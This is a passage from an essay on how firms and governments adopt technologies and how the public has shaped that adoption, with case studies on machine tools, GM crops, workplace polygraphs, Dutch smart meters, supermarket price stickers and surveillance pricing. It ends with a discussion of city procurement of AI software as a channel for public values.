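In a 1984 exchange in The New York Review of Books, B. Kuttner, who ran a tool-and-die firm, argued that small shops bought numerical control because it paid. Skilled handwork was still cheaper for a handful of parts, and a special machine was cheaper for very large batches. Numerical control suited batches in between, from about 50 to 2,000 parts. He had never seen the switch succeed without an experienced machinist in charge.

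Kuttner also claimed that small shops had about 90% of the machines. The journalist James Fallows corrected him, citing a 1983 inventory in which plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled equipment. But Fallows's figures also support Kuttner's argument in another way, because the same plants had 60% of all machine tools. By 1983, then, smaller plants had bought numerical control in proportion to the tools they owned, mostly without the Air Force's help.

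Japan's history with the technology also favours the economic explanation. *Computerized Machine Tools and the Transformation of US Manufacturing* (Boustan, Choi and Clingingsmith, 2022) describes how Japanese toolmakers spent the 1960s designing cheaper machines for small and medium-sized firms. American machines used sensors to measure the cutting edge's position. Japanese toolmakers left out the sensors and assumed that the tool had moved as instructed, which was not precise enough for aircraft at first but was fine for most other uses. By the early 1970s Japan dominated the market. If small Japanese firms also adopted numerical control, the Air Force's money probably better explains why American machines were so expensive than why the technology spread.

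This doesn't completely refute Noble. In Arthur's model, a technology improves as its buyers gain experience with it. By the 1960s manufacturers had long since shelved record-playback, so it never had buyers to improve it this way. We don't know what a cheap version would have been like after twenty years of development.

The two explanations are also hard to separate. Science for the People's *Technology and Productivity* points out that a firm choosing between numerical control and conventional machining ultimately cares about profit. A manager who wants control over machinists so that they can't hold down output also wants it for profit. Noble replies that this framing hides the conflict over who runs the shop. His point is fair, but his claim is still hard to test because a manager would buy the same machine for either reason.

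### What machinists could still change

A congressional committee held hearings on automation in October 1955, the same year the Air Force changed its order. In 1966 a national commission on automation called numerical control probably the most important advance in manufacturing since the assembly line. The public debate in those years was mostly about how many jobs automation would destroy, and hardly touched on whether a machinist or an office programmer should prepare the tape.

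Very few firms had adopted numerically controlled machine tools by the time of the debate in the 1950s and 1960s. Even in 1979, Noble put them at under 2% of American machine tools. Boustan and colleagues estimate that all metal industries had very low exposure in the early 1970s, and that by 1990 the machines made up as much as 40% of the value of the tools in some industries. The debate therefore took place before the machines were widespread, but too late to affect record-playback, which disappeared before anyone outside the industry had a reason to care about it.

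Workers could still influence how employers used the machines. Managers had hoped that unskilled people could run them, but tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so many firms soon put skilled machinists back on the machines. Operators could slow a machine with a dial, and in some shops they set every dial to 70% or 80% of the programmed speed. Unions went on strike over pay for the new work, and one dispute closed General Electric's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in 1965.

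Noble compares the Lynn plant with a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, which had the same types of machines. At Lynn, only supervisors and programmers could edit the programs. Operators at Kongsberg routinely edited them, and one programmer said he didn't mind because the operator knew best. The Norwegian metalworkers' union hired a government computing centre in 1971 to study the new technology. The union later won agreements that gave it a right to take part in decisions about new systems, and a shop steward at Kongsberg examined each new system. Noble notes that the factory was unusual even for Norway and that its union was very strong. Kongsberg is still good evidence that buying a machine doesn't determine how much power managers get from it.

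Unions may also have protected jobs. Boustan and colleagues found that the industries most exposed to computerised tools became more productive and cut production workers, and that the losses fell mainly on non-union workers. Unionised firms may have adopted the tools more slowly or cut jobs more gradually. Either way, workers still benefited from having a say after firms had bought the tools.

### Seed that farmers chose and everyone ate

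GM seed spread much faster than automatic machine tools. American farmers could first buy it for the main field crops in 1996. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller, usually glyphosate, that would otherwise kill them. Insect-resistant crops contain a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce a protein toxic to certain caterpillars.

Farmers bought genetically modified seed because it made pests and weeds easier to control, even when it did not make them more money. The US Department of Agriculture found that in 1997 herbicide-tolerant cotton raised farmers' net returns, while herbicide-tolerant soybeans raised yields slightly and left returns unchanged. Farmers planted the soybeans anyway, presumably because they saved work.

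The largest group affected by genetically modified seed without buying it was the people who ate the food. Much of the crop became animal feed, cooking oil or sweetener, so shoppers couldn't recognise it, and American food companies didn't mention it on their packages. Organic farmers also had reason to worry, since pollen from a neighbour's field could reach their own.

The federal government had settled the main legal questions before the first sale. In 1986 the Reagan administration decided that existing laws were enough to regulate biotechnology, and divided the work among the Department of Agriculture, the Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1992 the FDA announced that it would treat food from GM plants much like other food. Safety consultations with the agency were voluntary, and companies had to label a product only if it differed significantly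 from the ordinary version, for example by containing an unexpected allergen.

The government did consider the matter, so its general permission was more deliberate than a legislature's silence about a technology it has never discussed. But officials gave that permission under old statutes, and Congress passed no new law. Shoppers also could do little in response, because they couldn't tell which food the permission covered.

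| Year | Herbicide-tolerant soybeans, % of US soybean acres | All GM corn, % of US corn acres |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 7 | – |
| 1997 | 17 | – |
| 1999 | 56 | – |
| 2000 | 54 | 25 |
| 2001 | 68 | 26 |
| 2002 | 75 | 34 |
| 2003 | 81 | 40 |
| 2004 | 85 | 47 |
| 2005 | 87 | 52 |
| 2006 | 89 | 61 |
| 2007 | 91 | 73 |
| 2008 | 92 | 80 |
| 2014 | 94 | 93 |
| 2025 | 96 | 94 |
| 2026 | 95 | 92 |

The first soybean figure is from USDA's *Genetically engineered soybean, cotton, and corn seeds have become widely adopted*, and the figures from 2000 onward are from USDA's *Genetically engineered (GE) soybean varieties by State and United States, 2000-2008* and *Genetically engineered (GE) corn varieties by State and United States, 2000-2008*. The dip in soybean adoption between 1999 and 2000 may not be real. USDA's *Adoption of Bioengineered Crops* explains that the department changed surveys that year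 and the earlier figures include some herbicide-tolerant varieties from conventional breeding.

### When Americans began to argue about GM food

Campaigners had fought field trials of engineered organisms in the 1980s, but the debate about food intensified around 1999 and 2000. A laboratory study in 1999 suggested that pollen from Bt corn could kill monarch butterfly caterpillars. The next year, manufacturers recalled taco shells that contained StarLink, a Bt corn that the government had approved only for animals. By then, GM varieties already covered more than half of soybean acres and a quarter of corn acres.

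Bt corn fell from 26% of corn acres in 1999 to 19% in 2000, but concern about butterflies may not have been the cause. USDA's *Adoption of Genetically Engineered Crops in the United States* notes that planting of Bt corn varies with how bad the insects are, and the change of survey makes the drop even harder to interpret.

Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified (GM) food, and it took effect in July 2016. By that year, herbicide-tolerant varieties covered 94% of US soybean acres, according to USDA's *Recent Trends in GE Adoption*. Later that July, a federal law replaced Vermont's with a national standard, which food companies had to follow from 1 January 2022. The federal law gave American shoppers a legal right to some information about GM ingredients 26 years after farmers first planted the seed, but it did not restrict what farmers could plant.

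Farmers could in principle reverse their choice quickly, because they buy new seed every year. Between USDA (2025) and USDA's *Corn planted acreage down 3% from 2025, soybean acreage up 5%* (2026), the GM share fell by two percentage points for corn, one for soybeans and three for upland cotton, though changes this small could easily be noise.

A single farmer can switch away from genetically modified seed next spring, but a whole country would need several years' notice, since farmers can only plant what seed companies breed and sell. USDA's *Agricultural Resources and Environmental Indicators, 2006 Edition* (2006) reports that private industry received 75% of the more than 4,200 new agricultural biotechnology patents from 1996 to 2000, and that the seed market became more concentrated as private research grew.

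### How European supermarkets refused

In a 2002 report, USDA expected herbicide-tolerant crops to keep spreading unless consumer sentiment changed radically. In Europe it already had.

British shoppers were willing to buy GM food at first. From February 1996 the supermarkets Sainsbury's and Safeway sold a purée made from GM tomatoes. It was clearly labelled, cost less by weight than ordinary purée, and sold well. That March, after years of official reassurance, the government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from eating infected beef. In the autumn, American GM soybeans began arriving mixed with conventional ones, so shops and shoppers could not easily avoid them.

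Iceland, a British frozen-food chain, announced in 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products. Most of the large British supermarkets followed in 1999, as did some chains on the continent and manufacturers such as Unilever and Nestlé in Britain. The GM tomato purée disappeared from the shelves. The EU approved no new GM crops between October 1998 and May 2004, and in June 1999 five member states declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

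Supermarkets and farmers are both enterprise buyers, but supermarkets were more exposed to consumers. Farmers sold their soybeans to grain traders who mostly didn't care about the variety, and never met the people who ate the crop. A supermarket's customers could shop elsewhere, and its name was on the packet. Once a few chains had told their suppliers to avoid GM ingredients, the suppliers had to find conventional soybeans or change their recipes, and the demand passed from them to traders and growers. Shoppers had no direct say over seed, but they could influence the supermarkets whose demands reached farmers.

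The refusal was also easy, because Europe grew hardly any GM crops. American retailers would have had to find conventional ingredients in a country where half the soybeans were already GM.

The supermarkets were a flawed channel for public consent. They responded to customers, and more to those who complained than to those who were happy to buy the purée. They dealt mainly with ingredients. European farmers kept feeding imported GM soybeans to their animals, and EU rules don't require a label on the resulting meat, milk or eggs. A World Trade Organization panel found in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals. Shoppers may also have been wrong about the danger. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. People can be owed a say even if they use it badly, but the possibility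 that they were wrong is a reason not to count the European outcome as a success just because the public got its way.

### The technologies nobody remembers

Machine tools and GM seed are famous partly because people fought over them, so they are a poor guide to how often adoption by firms becomes controversial. Suppose that firms adopt 200 technologies without public debate and that 10 of them later become controversial. Historians write one book each about nine of those 10 and three of the other 190. Someone who reads all 12 books will find controversy in three-quarters of the cases, although the true share is 5%.

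The bias can also run the other way, because historians may have missed technologies that harmed people too scattered or too poor to organise. Other technologies failed early and left little trace. Few people would have heard of record-playback, for example, if Noble hadn't tracked down the engineers who built it.

A fairer test would start from a list compiled without regard to controversy, such as every new type of equipment in a 1950 trade catalogue, and follow each item for thirty years. These two histories can show how a purchase shuts out other options and which ones stay open, but not how common the problem is.

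Comparing similar technologies that met with different reactions avoids some of this bias. Monsanto, the company behind herbicide-tolerant soybeans, also sold American farmers an insect-resistant potato. It stopped in 2001, after McDonald's and large potato processors rejected GM potatoes. In 2004 it shelved a herbicide-tolerant wheat before selling any, because buyers in Japan and Europe said they didn't want it and American farmers feared losing their exports. The company and the regulators were the same as for soybeans, but few farmers were growing the potato when its big customers objected, and none were growing the wheat.

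These cases suggest that an earlier debate about soybeans and corn could have changed the result, but probably only if it had reached the companies that buy the crops. Those companies would have been harder to persuade than McDonald's, because people recognise a chip as potato but consume most soybeans indirectly, as oil or by eating chickens fed on soy. Debate among citizens alone might have brought labels sooner, but it seems less likely to have stopped the planting, since the federal government and farmers both favoured the technology.

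An earlier debate would probably not have stopped numerical control of machine tools. The Air Force needed parts that no machinist could demonstrate, and Japanese firms later bought the technology for other reasons. But a debate before 1955 might have led the government to pay for record-playback as well, or for a programming language that a small shop could use. While American employers were still deciding who would program the machines, the debate might also have given machinists some of the rights over programming that the operators at Kongsberg won in the 1970s.

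## Lie detectors, smart meters and price scanners, where law changed adoption

Legislatures have sometimes changed how firms use a technology, or stopped them from using it. The US Congress barred most private employers from giving lie detector tests. The Dutch Senate blocked a plan to make smart electricity meters compulsory. Several American states required supermarkets to keep putting price stickers on every can after barcode scanners had made the stickers unnecessary. Employers had used lie detectors for decades before Congress acted, but Dutch grid operators had not yet begun their national programme when the Senate blocked the plan.

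### Lie detectors at work

A polygraph records changes in a person's circulation, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner compares the person's reactions to the questions that matter, such as whether they have ever stolen from an employer, with their reactions to other questions, and then gives an opinion on whether they are honest. But the machine records only signs of stress, so an honest applicant who badly needs the job may react just as a liar would.

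American employers gave lie detector tests to between 200,000 and 300,000 people in 1965, and to more than a million a year by the early 1980s. Most states let employers require a test. Applicants could refuse, but the employer could then hire someone else, so their consent meant little.

The scientific review that did most to discredit these tests was about a different employer, the federal government. In 1983 the Reagan administration wanted to use the polygraph more widely to trace leaks and screen staff with access to secrets, and to allow penalties for people who refused. Two members of Congress asked Congress's Office of Technology Assessment to review the evidence. *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) found some support for using the test to investigate specific crimes and very little for using it to screen people. It could not give a single accuracy figure because results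 varied so much between studies.

Even a fairly accurate test does badly at screening if most applicants are honest. Suppose a chain of shops tests 1,000 applicants, 50 of whom would steal, and the test correctly classifies nine in ten of both the honest and the dishonest. It flags 45 of the people who would steal, but it also flags 95 of the 950 honest people, so two-thirds of those who fail are honest. Now suppose money disappears from an office and one of the four people with a key took it. The same test flags the thief nine times in ten and each innocent colleague one time in ten, so on average three out of four people who fail are guilty.

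Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988. The Act generally bars private employers from asking anyone to take a lie detector test, using the results, or punishing a person for refusing, according to the Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #36* (2008). Workers and applicants can sue an employer that breaks these rules.

The Act's exemptions only partly match the evidence. An employer that has lost money or property may ask a reasonably suspected employee who had access to it to take a polygraph test. The evidence was strongest for this kind of use. But security firms and drug manufacturers may also screen some applicants, and the Act doesn't apply to federal, state or local governments, even though the government's own plans had prompted the review. National security may justify accepting more mistakes about honest people, but it doesn't make the test more accurate.

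Many employers turned to written honesty tests, which ask applicants about things such as past thefts or their opinion of people who steal. The Act covers mechanical and electrical devices, so it doesn't apply to paper questionnaires, and in 1987, 48 states had no legal barriers to such tests. By 1990 Congress's researchers were studying these tests too, in a report that the American Polygraph Association (1990) reprinted in its journal. Applicants no longer had to sit attached to a machine, which was a real improvement. But an employer could still reject an honest person because of a doubtful score, and the arithmetic of screening is the same for written tests as for polygraphs.

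The Act's definition of a lie detector includes voice stress analysers and similar devices that an employer uses to judge whether someone is honest. Software that judged an applicant's honesty from her voice would probably count, while software that scored her typed answers might not.

### Smart meters in the Netherlands

A smart meter records a household's energy use at short intervals and sends the readings to the local grid operator. In 2008 the Dutch government proposed putting one in every home. The meters would measure electricity every fifteen minutes and gas every hour, and the grid operator could use them to cut off a household's supply remotely. Anyone who refused a meter risked a fine of up to €17,000 or six months in prison. Cuijpers and Koops (2012), in *Smart metering and privacy in Europe*, point out that EU law at the time did not explicitly require households to accept a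 smart meter.

The Dutch data protection authority objected to the first version of the plan, partly because it did not require consent. The minister of economic affairs then added a rule that grid operators needed a household's consent before passing its hourly or fifteen-minute readings to energy suppliers, though suppliers would still get daily readings without consent. That satisfied the authority, and the lower house passed the plan in July 2008.

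The Dutch consumers' association still had doubts and paid two legal scholars at Tilburg University to examine the plan. In *Het wetsvoorstel ‘slimme meters’*, Cuijpers and Koops (2008) tested it against Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, under which a state may interfere with people's private lives and homes only where this is necessary in a democratic society. Detailed readings can reveal when people are at home and how many there are. They concluded that the government had not shown why it needed such readings or why every household had to take part. They suggested that a display inside the home might save at least as much energy without any readings leaving the house.

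The plan then went to the Senate (Eerste Kamer), which can accept or reject a bill but can't amend it. The minister had told senators that the European consumers' organisation saw no privacy problem. The Dutch association, which sat on that organisation's board, replied that it had not yet taken a position. Senators put off their vote on 31 March 2009 to ask the minister about this (Eerste Kamer, 2009). In a speech, one senator cited the Tilburg study, as well as a poll in which the public did not support the plan and doubts about whether it would save even the expected 2% of energy. On 7 April the Senate refused to pass the bills unless the minister changed them.

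Cuijpers and Koops are the main source for this history and also wrote the study that influenced it, so they might overstate the study's importance. The senator's speech supports their account. But they also report that the threat of prison especially alarmed senators, who could have noticed that threat without a legal study.

Under the amended law, passed in February 2011, households could keep the old meter, accept a smart meter but have the operator stop reading it, accept the standard arrangement, or agree to more detailed readings. Under the standard arrangement, the operator read the meter every two months, for the annual bill, when someone moved house or changed supplier, and when it needed a reading to manage the grid.

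Most Dutch households accepted a smart meter once they were free to refuse. In 2012 and 2013 the grid operators installed meters at nearly 600,000 addresses, and 1.7% of households refused. A 2017 survey found a higher refusal rate, 11% of those offered a meter, mostly because of news reports that the meters were unreliable. By the end of 2020 the operators had installed 7.1 million meters, according to the monitoring report *Monitoringrapportage 2020 Convenant 10 PJ energiebesparing Gebouwde Omgeving*. That was 84.5% of the 8.4 million small users they had planned to approach, and the pandemic had delayed offers to some of the rest. The Dutch therefore reached the EU's target of 80% of consumers by 2020 without threatening people with prison for refusing.

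This high rate of acceptance is weaker evidence of consent than it looks, because a household that did nothing would normally get the meter. In Privacy First's *Opt-in, now that's clever!*, the computer scientist Jaap-Henk Hoepman argues that the law should have required people to opt in. He notes that someone who moves into a house with a smart meter has to ask the operator to switch off the readings. The grid operators did not need to evade the amended law, since its default gave them most of what they wanted.

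The Tilburg study was right about displays. In research described in the monitoring report, households with a wall display used 2.2% less electricity and 6.9% less gas, but researchers found no direct saving from phone apps. Yet by 2020 energy companies had supplied only about 300,000 displays, compared with 1.8 million apps. If the original plan had gone ahead, households would have had to give up a good deal of privacy for a method of saving energy that mostly didn't work.

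The right to keep an old meter lasted until the end of 2025. From 1 January 2026, every small connection in the Netherlands must have a smart or digital meter, according to a notice in the official gazette, Staatscourant (2025). The meter must measure the power a household uses separately from the power it returns to the grid, for example from solar panels, according to Netbeheer Nederland's *FAQ Energiewet* (2025). *End of exercise for the reversing meter* (2026), from the solar company Zonnefabriek, warns that people who keep refusing can expect high fines. But another Staatscourant notice (2025) still provides for meters that cannot send readings or have that function switched off. Households can therefore no longer refuse the device, but they can still stop the grid operator from reading it remotely.

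### Prices on cans

A Marsh supermarket in Troy, Ohio, began scanning barcodes on 26 June 1974. *Reading Between the Lines* (Gerena, 2014) traces the system to an effort by the whole grocery industry to agree on a standard product code. Scanners made checkout faster and helped shops track their stock. With scanners, cashiers no longer needed a price on each item, so supermarkets planned to show prices only on the shelf.

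Stamping prices took a lot of work. Reason's *Future Shock in the Grocery*, a 1970s article hostile to the opponents of barcodes, reports that American grocers sold 170 billion cans and boxes a year. The manufacturers' trade association expected the barcode system to save several hundred million dollars a year and to let the average supermarket employ 18 clerks instead of 22. The retail clerks' union and the Consumer Federation of America, which represented 208 organisations, opposed the plan. The manufacturers accused the union of paying consumer groups to campaign. The clerks had jobs to protect, but shoppers also had a reason to want the stickers. Without a price on the can, they had to remember the shelf price to notice an overcharge at the till.

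States began to require a price on each item while scanners were still uncommon. By 1981 at least six states had such laws, including New York, Michigan and Massachusetts, but only about 3,500 of the country's roughly 25,000 supermarkets had scanners. In a research memo, the Alaska Legislature (1985) counted eight states with these laws. A consumer advocate quoted in the memo thought unit pricing, which shows the price per ounce or pound, had attracted less attention in California because unions didn't oppose it, not necessarily because shoppers cared less. This suggests unions had a lot of influence over which pricing issues legislators heard about.

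The two sides disagreed about what the laws cost. Supporters cited an analysis of figures from the Giant supermarket chain, in which removing the stickers accounted for only 23% of the possible savings. A consulting economist put the gain at $1.13 to $2.27 per shopper per year. *When Little Things Mean a Lot*, a later economics paper, argues that the laws were inefficient because they raised shops' costs and therefore prices. It compares large supermarket chains in New York, New Jersey and Connecticut, neighbouring states with different rules. This comparison is better evidence than a forecast from the 1970s, though rents and wages also differ between the three states. Shoppers may well have paid more for the stickers than they gained in corrected overcharges.

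Many stores didn't comply. Michigan's attorney general accused Walmart of leaving 80% of the items in some stores without a price, and the company paid $1.5 million to settle, according to NBC News' *What ever happened to price tags?*. Home Depot paid $3.8 million in Massachusetts. Edgar Dworsky, who wrote the Massachusetts rules as an assistant attorney general, said some retailers treated fines as a cost of doing business while they lobbied for repeal.

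The lobbying worked in Massachusetts. Since January 2013, grocers there have been able to stop pricing individual items if they install one scanner in the aisles for every 5,000 square feet, so that shoppers can check prices. Dworsky's website, Consumer World, reports that shops removed the stickers quickly but fell short on the new duties. He was defending his own law, but the complaint is plausible, since shops save money by removing stickers and have to spend money on scanners. In Philadelphia, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stores Find It Expensive to Make Public Guess at Prices*, a grocer had to price individual items only if inspectors found more overcharges than undercharges in three consecutive inspections, and could stop after passing four. The cost of pricing items therefore fell on the shops whose scanners were most often wrong in the shop's favour.

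### Digital price tags and personal prices

Some of the same groups are now arguing about electronic shelf labels, small screens that let a shop change its prices from a computer. Smith (2026), in *Put A Tag On It*, links the two disputes, since critics worry that the new labels will let shops vary prices with demand or even by customer. A shop could use the labels to raise the price of ice cream on a hot afternoon. They aren't much use for charging two people in the same aisle different prices, because everyone can read them, but a shop could do that through an app or a loyalty card. In 2024 Walmart announced plans to put the labels in 2,300 stores by the end of 2026, according to JBizNews' *Maryland Becomes First State to Ban AI-Driven Grocery Surveillance Pricing*.

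New York passed a law in 2025 that requires businesses to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. In 2026 other states went further and restricted the practice, often called surveillance pricing. Maryland was the first, with a law for food retailers and delivery services that was due to take effect on 1 October, with fines of up to $10,000 for a first violation. Grocers must also keep a price the same for at least one business day but may still use electronic labels, according to the Washington Examiner's *Maryland is expected to ban surveillance pricing*. Connecticut has also restricted the use of shoppers' data to set prices, according to the Associated Press' *Consumer apprehension rises as US retailers adopt AI pricing tools* (2026).

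New Jersey's governor signed the Fair Price Protection Act on 23 July 2026. It bans the use of personal data to vary grocery prices, and customers can sue shops that break it. Most of the law takes effect on 1 August 2027. According to the law firm Skadden (2026), it also stops shops from introducing new electronic labels for a year while a state agency studies them, although shops can keep, repair and replace those they already have. Another law firm, Morgan Lewis, says this freeze starts on 1 February 2027 (*New Jersey Enacts Fair Price Protection Act Prohibiting Surveillance Pricing for Groceries*, 2026). If that is right, shops had about six months after the signing to install as many labels as they liked. This gave them a reason to hurry, but there is no evidence yet that they did.

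New York's legislature passed a ban on surveillance pricing in June 2026 but left electronic price labels alone (Campbell, 2026, *NY lawmakers vote to ban ‘surveillance pricing,’ but digital price tags survive*). On 19 November the governor was still deciding whether to sign it. The state's Business Council had just started a six-figure campaign against the bill, arguing that it would prevent some personal discounts (Clark, 2026, *Tish James vs. The Business Council on surveillance pricing*). The attorney general's office, which helped to write the bill, disputes that reading. In New Jersey, independent grocers had raised a similar concern about loyalty schemes. The concern deserves an answer, because a discount based on what someone usually buys is also a personal price, and many shoppers like getting one.

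Unions are again among the main opponents. The grocery workers' union praised New Jersey's freeze. *Priced Out, Pushed Out* (Glottmann and Cosby, 2026), a paper from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO union federation, warns of billions of dollars in lost wages. It argues that policymakers have "a narrowing window" to act because grocery chains are installing the labels so fast.

### What made the laws possible

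| | Lie detectors | Dutch smart meters | Price stickers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm people could see | Honest people failing tests | Prison for refusing, readings from inside the home | No price on the can to check at the till |
| Organised opponents | Unions and civil liberties groups | Consumers' association | Retail clerks' union and consumer groups |
| Legislature | Congress, after some states | Senate, which could block the plan | A minority of states |
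| Cost of changing the equipment | Almost nothing | Low, before mass installation | Over $100,000 for a shop's scanners, but the laws left them in place |

People didn't need to understand the technology to object to it. A worker knows that she has taken a lie detector test, and a shopper can see that a can has no price on it. The Dutch meters had not yet harmed most households, but a prison sentence for refusing one was easy to understand. The insurer's callers are less able to object, because they don't know software is scoring them.

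The organised groups often had their own reasons to get involved. The retail clerks wanted to protect their jobs, and shoppers benefited from the clerks' money and experience. Job applicants have no comparable organisation, yet the polygraph law protects them too, perhaps because employers also tested existing staff and unions spoke up for those workers. Applicants rejected by AI may also have to rely on a group that shares their interests.

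It also matters which side needs the legislature to act. The Dutch government needed a new law before grid operators could force meters on unwilling households, so the plan could not go ahead without the Senate's agreement. American supermarkets and employers needed no new law, so their opponents had to get one passed in each state or in Congress. Most states never required price stickers. Like the supermarkets, a company that buys AI can usually go ahead if the legislature does nothing.

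Lawmakers interfered less with equipment that was expensive or already in place. An employer could stop using the polygraph overnight and lose very little. Most Dutch homes did not yet have smart meters when the Senate objected. But no state made supermarkets remove their scanners, and New Jersey lets shops keep the electronic labels they have. Governments can regulate AI in the same way, by restricting what an organisation does with a system it has already bought. The insurer could keep its scoring software and stop using the scores to set pay. This would cost the insurer little, but it wouldn't remove other kinds of lock-in, such as the loss of supervisors who know how to judge a call.

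These three successes suggest why some victories last longer than others, though not how often such campaigns fail. The polygraph law has survived since 1988, probably in part because employers had a cheap, legal substitute and so had little reason to fight for repeal. Price stickers cost supermarkets money every week, while each shopper gained only a little from them, so supermarkets had more reason to keep lobbying against the stickers than shoppers had to keep defending them. Dutch households lost the right to keep an old meter only after most had voluntarily given theirs up.

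## Procurement standards as a channel for public values

Campaigners needed years to get the laws on lie detectors and price stickers. A buyer can act sooner by attaching a condition to its next purchase. For example, a council buying software to sort benefit claims could reject any product that flags more than 2% of honest claimants for investigation. If enough councils did this, vendors would have good reason to build better products. Claimants would benefit without any new law, though they might have had no say in the condition.

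### From specification to exit

The council has to put its condition in the specification, the document that describes what it wants to buy. It then has to count the condition when scoring bids, write it into the contract, test for it before the software goes live, and monitor it afterwards. The council also needs a way to end the contract if the vendor breaks the condition. The condition can be dropped at any of these stages.

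The best evidence on how procurement standards work in practice comes from *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025). The researchers interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities, most of them in IT or innovation departments, between December 2023 and June 2024. They recruited through their own contacts and referrals, and most of the cities were large. They did not interview vendors or residents. Five of the seven cities could not build AI systems themselves, so they depended on what vendors sold.

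Staff can only specify what they know to ask for. One team bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it might give residents false answers. The cities' usual questions about software covered topics such as security and ease of set-up, and were based on the assumption that a program does what its makers intended.

Scoring can also let a low price outweigh a condition. In one city, ten employees each scored every bidder from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan. Suppose the council awards up to 40 points for price, 50 for how well the software works and 10 for fairness to claimants. Vendor A scores 30, 42 and 9, for a total of 81. Vendor B scores 40, 42 and 2, for a total of 84, and wins even though its software does badly on fairness. The council can prevent this by making the 2% limit a condition of entry, so that bidders who fail to meet it are excluded whatever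 their price.

Lawyers on each side usually start from their own standard contract templates. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that it had agreed to a maximum of five support calls. Cities had to sign before they could use systems behind a vendor's paywall, so they couldn't properly test them first. Once harms came to light, three interviewees regretted terms they had accepted, and cities seldom reopened a contract.

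An acceptance test may also be too small to find the problem. Suppose the software wrongly flags 10% of honest claimants with disabilities. If the council's test includes only ten such claimants, there is a 35% chance that the software flags none of them.

Often nobody monitors how well these systems work. One city wanted to know whether its gunshot detection system still worked, but the vendor shared no evaluations, so staff had to create their own measures. Four interviewees evaluated systems themselves, and seven thought the vendor should do it, though a vendor has little reason to look for results that make its product look bad.

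A buyer's power here comes from the threat to leave, and the strength of that threat varies a lot. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it disliked the AI notetaker, while others could not switch off AI features in business software they needed every day.

### Purchases that skip the process

Many AI purchases never go through these stages. Cities let employees buy things below a certain price at their own discretion, often with a government purchasing card. A procurement director told Johnson and colleagues that the purpose was to concentrate on the riskiest projects, with price as the measure of risk. Price works as a measure for pencils, but it is a poor measure of what an AI system can do to people. One city's generative AI pilot cost $5. In another city, an employee used a free transcription tool that gathered data without proper consent and could have exposed information about residents.

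Gifts can escape review in the same way. Palantir, a data analysis company, gave New Orleans its predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift". A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has signed, usually without renegotiating the terms.

Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire AI most often by these routes, and that most reform efforts miss these purchases because they target the formal tender. Nineteen interviews can't establish what share of purchases take these routes. Some purchases also matter more than others. A system that decides thousands of benefit claims will probably cost enough to need a tender, whereas a $20 subscription may affect only the emails of the employee who uses it. But if caseworkers use a general chatbot to help decide claims, a cheap subscription can affect claimants as much as the expensive system does.

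The gap seems fairly easy to close. One city sends everything that involves a vendor, including donations, through a central review. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review that employees request before acquiring any system, whatever its price.

A review still depends on what the vendor will reveal. Interviewees described vendors that cited intellectual property and refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups, or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. Some companies may have had real secrets to protect, and nobody asked them for their side, but a product's error rate for women seems unlikely to help a competitor copy it. Staff also struggled with the answers they did get. One privacy specialist could ask a vendor for its model's accuracy but did not know what figure would be good enough.

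The reviewer's power to reject a purchase mattered most. One city's policy required its IT director's approval, so she could drop a purchase when the vendor told her that basic information on its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases often went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

### Buying software as making policy

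Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) argue in *Procurement as Policy* that designing software often involves making policy, not just carrying out decisions that somebody else has made. Designers choose what a system should predict, which errors are worse, what data it learns from and how staff see its results. If the council's software learns from claims that investigators picked out in the past, it will look for whatever those investigators found suspicious, which may not be fraud. If its designers decide that missing one fraudster is as bad as flagging ten honest people, they have settled a question on which voters disagree.

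A US federal agency that wanted to make such a choice by regulation would normally have to publish a proposal, take public comments and give reasons that a court can review. An agency that buys a product with the same choice built in can skip these steps, because federal law exempts contracts from the usual notice-and-comment requirement. Procurement rules exist mainly to secure a good price and fair competition, and they generally allow only losing bidders, not claimants, to challenge a contract.

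Mulligan and Bamberger's main example is COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants. Eric Loomis challenged Wisconsin's use of it in sentencing, partly because it might treat men and women differently. His case reached the state's supreme court, but no court could establish how the software used gender. When he asked the US Supreme Court to hear the case, the federal government conceded that using gender in such scores raised a serious constitutional question, but advised against taking the case, partly because it was unclear how COMPAS used gender. Mulligan and Bamberger found no sign that Wisconsin had ever considered how the software should treat gender, and concluded that the state had left the choice to the vendor.

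Other governments also knew little about the algorithms they used. Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman asked 42 agencies in 23 states for records on six algorithmic programs. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, could supply both the algorithm and substantial detail on its development. Most agencies had no record of what problem the software was meant to solve or how they would judge its success.

A software setting applies to everyone, which makes it much more like a rule than one official's decision. Governments have always let officials make such choices without public comment, but a judge who is harsh on young men affects only the defendants in her court, and another judge may be lenient. People can also challenge the software's results in court, but a lawsuit is a poor substitute for an earlier say. Teachers in Houston sued over software that rated their work, and the city's school district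 agreed in a 2017 settlement to stop dismissing teachers mainly on the basis of those ratings, but by then it had already used them.

Mulligan and Bamberger want a full administrative procedure only for design decisions that limit an agency's later discretion or involve choosing between competing values. Requiring one for every purchase would be slow. Most agencies lack the technical knowledge to recognise such decisions, so Mulligan and Bamberger proposed central teams of experts, modelled on two federal groups, 18F and the US Digital Service. The Trump administration closed 18F in March 2025 and had already turned the US Digital Service into the US DOGE Service. The proposals that depend less on central experts are published impact assessments, public discussion of particular systems, and "contestable design", software that shows staff the values built into it and lets them question its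 results.

### Who writes the standards

Buyers rarely invent their conditions from scratch. They can take them from government instructions, model contracts and technical standards.

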